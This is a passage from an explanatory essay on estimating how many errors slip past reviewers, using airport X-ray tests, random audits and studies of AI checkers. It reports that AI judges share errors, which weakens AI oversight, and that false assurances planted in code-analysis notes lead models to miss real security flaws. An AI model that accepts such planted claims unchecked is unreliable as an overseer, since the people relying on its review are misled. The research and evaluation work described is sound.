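The largest test of this comes from airports, which add fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners who spotted more fake weapons also did better in the covert tests, so the images distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the fake ones. An airport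 that relied on the fake images alone would overestimate how many real weapons its screeners catch.

Part of the reason may be that some fake images look wrong, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found this kind of flaw in about one in six images. They estimated that without such flaws, the miss rate at the airport they studied would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners may also come to recognise images they have seen before. Buser and colleagues found that screeners got better at detecting the fake images over the four years, but couldn't tell whether they had become better at spotting threats in general or had learned the images.

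In the airport study, each screener had to see roughly 100 images before individual results could be compared with even modest reliability. Decisions that could affect someone's job required about 214 images per screener on average. An office that plants five errors per employee each year can combine the results to judge its review process, but five errors per person are too few to rank employees.

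Planted errors can also be too easy to find if they contradict something else in the document. For example, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* changed a number in a paper's abstract or introduction but left the correct one in the results, so a careful reader could catch the error by comparing the two passages. Many real AI errors don't contradict anything else in the document, as when the delivery company's slide gave only the 18%. A company could make its planted errors more realistic by copying real errors that it discovered late.

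The number of errors in a document also affects what share of them is found, at least by AI checkers. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on program files with a known number of security flaws. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, found 91% of the flaws in C files that contained one flaw and 39% in files that contained nine. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to plant only a few errors in each document.

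### Random audits

In a random audit, somebody picks items by chance and checks each thoroughly against its source. If a share p of all items is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, and it comes to roughly:

upper limit = 3 ÷ n

If an auditor checks 300 summaries and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, so a company that produces 10,000 summaries a year could still have around 100 wrong ones. If the auditor had found six errors, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 4.3%.

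For the software team that fully checks 50 changes a month, one month without a fault puts the upper limit on the fault rate at about 6%, three times the 2% rate it started with. Six such months lower the limit to 1%. In the earlier example, a careful review was worthwhile if more than one change in 80 (1.25%) was faulty. The 1% limit is below that threshold, so the team would have a good reason to check less, provided the tool and the work had stayed much the same.

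This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only a share d of them, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3 ÷ (n × d), so at a 50% detection rate, 300 apparently clean items give a limit of 2%. An auditor who cannot recognise a certain kind of error will find none, however common it is. The auditor therefore needs the source documents, enough time and some knowledge of the subject. Planting a few errors in the sample would give a rough estimate of d. Small audits are also no use for very rare errors, however serious, such as the break-ins that Anthropic found in its test records.

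A company that records each time a user runs into a fault can also estimate, without an audit, the chance that the next fault a user meets will be a new one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) calculates this by dividing the number of faults met exactly once by the total number of encounters. If users have run into known faults 100 times, and eight of those faults have come up only once, the chance is roughly 8%. The study tested this on simulated data, but few companies log repeat encounters, and users can't report an error they don't recognise.

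### AI systems as second reviewers

AI is an obvious candidate for the second reviewer because it can read everything at little cost, but it can miss many errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into data that people had extracted from published documents, then had a model check the result. The model caught two of the 61 errors: one of ten wrong dates, none of seven wrong descriptions of a document's aim, none of 40 swapped entries and one of four irrelevant pieces of text. It also cited page numbers as the source for some of the wrong entries.

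Newer systems do better, though their results vary with the type of error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), one AI reviewer found 47% of planted changes to mathematical notation, while another found 10% of reasoning errors. Some of these systems give just five to ten comments per paper, so they may leave out errors they could find.

Two AI checkers tend to make mistakes on the same items, which is a problem for using them as a cheap way to apply the two-reviewer formula. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten AI judges were wrong about the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they always coincided. Ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

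A correlation of 0.21 sounds small, but it does a lot of damage to the formula. Suppose a set of documents contains 1,000 errors and two AI checkers miss errors with about that correlation:

| | Each checker finds 500 | Each checker finds 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors both would find if they were independent | 250 | 40 |
| Errors both find | 302 | 74 |
| Errors at least one finds | 698 | 326 |
| Total according to the formula | 828 | 541 |
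| Unfound errors according to the formula | 130 | 215 |
| Errors actually unfound | 302 | 674 |

The formula underestimates the number of unfound errors by more than half in the first case and by about two thirds in the second. The second case is realistic for difficult material, since the two AI reviewers of scientific manuscripts described at the start found 12% to 22% of planted errors. Hossain and colleagues measured all wrong verdicts, including false alarms, so the correlation between misses alone could be higher or lower.

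Two strong models could each find more errors and still give a misleading estimate of how many remain, because better models tend to make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Choosing checkers from different developers should therefore help somewhat, but choosing a different type of AI may not. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built differently.

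Checkers become even less independent if one sees the other's conclusions. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models short pieces of code with notes from a code-analysis program, and had them look for security flaws. The researchers put a false assurance in some notes, such as a claim that the code checks a value before using it, and a false alarm in others, claiming that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same code, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations, and sometimes raised it.

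The models' answers suggest why. After an alarm, a model tended to go to the line in question and find the check, but after an assurance it often just repeated the claim. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted about three quarters of both kinds, so it could detect most false assurances but usually hadn't checked them.

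Telling a model to treat the notes as unverified claims worked at first but failed in a repeat test. Checking the notes in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances. A second model improved by half as much, which could be chance. The researchers wrote the false notes themselves, and the study doesn't cover the leading American models. Still, a company that wants an independent second check should withhold the first reviewer's "no problems found", as screening programmes do when they don't show the second radiologist the first one's findings.

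A workplace should avoid telling an AI checker how many errors to expect. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), giving GPT-5.4 the expected number raised its score for reporting the right count from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for identifying the right errors stayed at 0.20.

A person and an AI system make a more promising pair. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that human and AI reviewers mostly commented on different paragraphs, so together they may catch errors that either would miss alone. However, this pairing can make the formula overestimate the total. If the two find 12 and 10 errors with only one in common, the formula gives a total of 120, but the overlap may be small because they were looking for different things. False alarms also inflate the estimate, so somebody has to confirm each reported error before counting it.

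Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of examples with known answers. An office could have an expert check 200 AI outputs against their sources, then run each AI checker on the same 200. Comparing the results would show how many of the known errors each checker misses and how often the checkers miss the same ones. The expert would need to repeat the exercise when a supplier updates a model. Any error the expert overlooks would still count as a correct answer.
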